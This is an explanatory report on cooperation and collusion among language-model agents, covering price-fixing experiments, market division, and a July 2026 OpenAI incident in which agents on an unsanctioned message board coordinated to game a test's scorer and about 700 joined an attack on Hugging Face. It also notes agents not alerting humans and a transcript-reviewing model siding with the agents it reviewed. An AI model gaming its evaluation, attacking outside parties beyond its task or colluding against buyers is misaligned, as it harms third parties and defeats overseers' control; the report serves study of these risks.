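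To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers examined the agents' notes. Of 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were about avoiding one. The researchers then reset runs to an earlier period and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the agent set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the notes alone because it shows that the text affects the price. The agents also tended to lower their prices after a competitor did, and this response faded over several periods.

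These patterns fit a cooperative equilibrium of a repeated game, but they don't prove that the agents reached one. With the first prompt, some prices even exceeded the level that maximises joint profit, which suggests that the agents were partly just cautious about cutting prices. If an agent could earn more by steadily undercutting a competitor whose strategy is held fixed, the high prices are a mistake that happens to benefit both firms. The distinction makes no difference to buyers, but it matters to a regulator because improved models may stop making the mistake but may still sustain an equilibrium.

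Agents can also collude by dividing up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents chose how much of several goods to produce, and they divided production of the goods between them. A similar division of labour would count as a success in Clean Up.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

Researchers arranged for the agents in these markets to meet, but in July 2026 agents at OpenAI began to cooperate even though the company meant them to work separately. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into that way.

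METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to investigate, joined by one from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. Most were looking for a way to get a passing score on tasks they thought impossible. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

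The agents divided the work. One agent with a large remaining budget sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often delegated parts of their tasks. Agents marked shared resources with an owner, and could veto a plan or ask others to hold off. These rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when none did.

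Some conventions spread by imitation. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox never received a message in it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea because the main list had grown too long. Its partner began using the new mailbox, and other agents copied the arrangement, which nobody had designed for them.

The investigators noticed no free-riding, although language models have often withheld contributions in public goods games. One reason may be that a general way to fool the scorer would have helped nearly every agent on the board. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, while 21 mentioned helping peers or the group (an agent could have more than one motive). Still, an agent pursuing only its own task could have let others take the risks, so a shared goal doesn't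 fully explain the absence of free-riding.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some experiments could inform the group only if an agent risked failing its own task. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. One agent still had a very large budget and hesitated, but others urged it on and it agreed, reasoning that its own prospects might already be close to zero. Another promised to take part, then tried to postpone by two hours. A third agent told it that the results could save hundreds of others, and it appears to have given in, though METR did not confirm that the agent ran the experiment.

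Both agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, because they had already seen an answer they weren't supposed to have, so their sacrifice was smaller than it looks. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 500 others by 0.1 percentage points each. The group would gain half a pass on average, and the agent would give up one fiftieth of a pass. When an agent that still hoped to pass asked about using a risky technique, another advised it to wait because its chance was worth more. Another agent, which had come up with one of the experiments, cancelled its own experiment when it judged the risk too high for the likely benefit. An agent giving up a good chance of passing would be the clearest evidence of altruism, and the cases METR describes in detail are weaker evidence than that.

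The agents' concern for others rarely extended to Hugging Face. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but few changed their behaviour. One agent refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. A few considered alerting a human, but none did. One justified continuing partly by noting that its peers were doing the same.

### Why the agents helped one another

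Sociology researcher Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University offers three hypotheses in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026). Developers train models to be helpful and agreeable, so the agents may have yielded to persuasion. They may have imitated the solidarity and self-sacrifice described in human texts. The third hypothesis is that their training rewarded groups for reaching a joint goal. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, favours this explanation, since training on individual reward alone should discourage an agent from lowering its own score.

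Another LessWrong post, *Liquid intelligence*, doubts the training explanation but says it is hard to rule out. It cites *The AI in the Mirror* and reports that GPT Sol cooperates more when told it is playing against itself. METR estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack and an unreleased OpenAI model for nearly all the rest.

Each explanation suggests a different experiment:

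| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Let agents see that a sacrifice would help, but remove all requests and pressure | Sacrifices become rare |
| Human texts | Test the model before any training on rewards | The tendency is already there |
| Training on a joint goal | Compare otherwise identical models trained on group and individual rewards | The group-trained model sacrifices more |
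| Recognising copies | Tell agents that their peers are different models | Sacrifices become rare |

Several explanations could be true at once. For instance, group training could make an agent more willing to obey a peer. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they treated messages from peers as instructions. But the investigation did not cover the causes in training, and OpenAI has deactivated the main model and closed it to researchers. Experiments on other models could show which explanations are plausible in general, but not which ones account for the agents' behavior in July.

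METR's account is strong evidence that large-scale cooperation among agents took place, because the investigators had the messages themselves and about 1,300 transcripts. It is weaker evidence of the agents' motives, because the investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that all important redactions were marked. A single incident, in a test with many impossible tasks, can't show how often agents would behave this way elsewhere.

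A simulated town can be restarted, so in principle it suits such questions better. But when a company runs one with its own models and publishes a striking episode, this shows only that the behaviour is possible. To support a claim about how common it is, the company would need to publish the prompts and all the runs, including the dull ones, and let others repeat them with different models. The simulation would also need to include outsiders and record their losses. Otherwise, if ten agents share a well peacefully by diverting water from the next village, a record of the town alone will show only cooperation.

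### Leaving cooperation to one's agents

People may also use agents to avoid the cost of cooperating. The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society* reports on a model of this by Christoph Adami's team at Michigan State University. Simulated people play a public goods game in small groups, and AI agents take the place of some of their neighbours. Over 10,000 generations, people who earn more leave more descendants, with occasional mutations. The researchers tried three policies:

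- When the agents always cooperated, the people became no more cooperative.
- When people could set how cooperative the agents near them were, they evolved to make the agents cooperate while they defected themselves.
- When the agents copied the person they were playing with, cooperation became worthwhile for that person more easily.

A short calculation explains all three. With N players and a multiplier of r, a contribution of 1 returns r/N to the contributor, so with r = 3 and N = 5 it returns 0.6 and loses 0.4. Having generous neighbours adds to everyone's income but doesn't change that loss. If m neighbours copy the player, however, one decision to contribute produces 1 + m contributions, and contributing pays when

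$$\frac{r\,(1+m)}{N} > 1$$

In the example, one copying neighbour is enough to make contributing pay, because the return rises to 1.2. If all four neighbours copy the player, contributing pays at any r above 1, so the dilemma disappears.

With the second policy, a person who controls two agents can tell both to contribute, and receives 1.2 without paying anything. This works only because the agents bear the cost. If the owner had to pay for the agents' contributions, each would again cost 1 and return 0.6, and a selfish owner would tell the agents to defect. The model therefore supports the warning that people will exploit agents whose costs fall on someone else. It assumes that agents observe people perfectly and leaves out social norms and punishment, and its authors say that the results don't carry over directly to real settings.

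Experiments with people have had mixed results. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews studies in which delegating to an agent increased cooperation in public goods games. Delegation seems to act as a commitment in these games, because people can't change course in anger halfway through. In the Michigan State model, by contrast, people still make their own move alongside their agents and can defect.

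*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) cites experiments in which people asked for more dishonesty when they could give a machine a general goal than when they had to specify each action. A firm that tells a pricing agent to maximise long-run profit is giving it such a goal, and does not have to ask for collusion. Experimenters could test whether general goals have a similar effect in markets by having people choose between a general instruction and an explicit rule against undercutting competitors, and showing some of them how much buyers lose.
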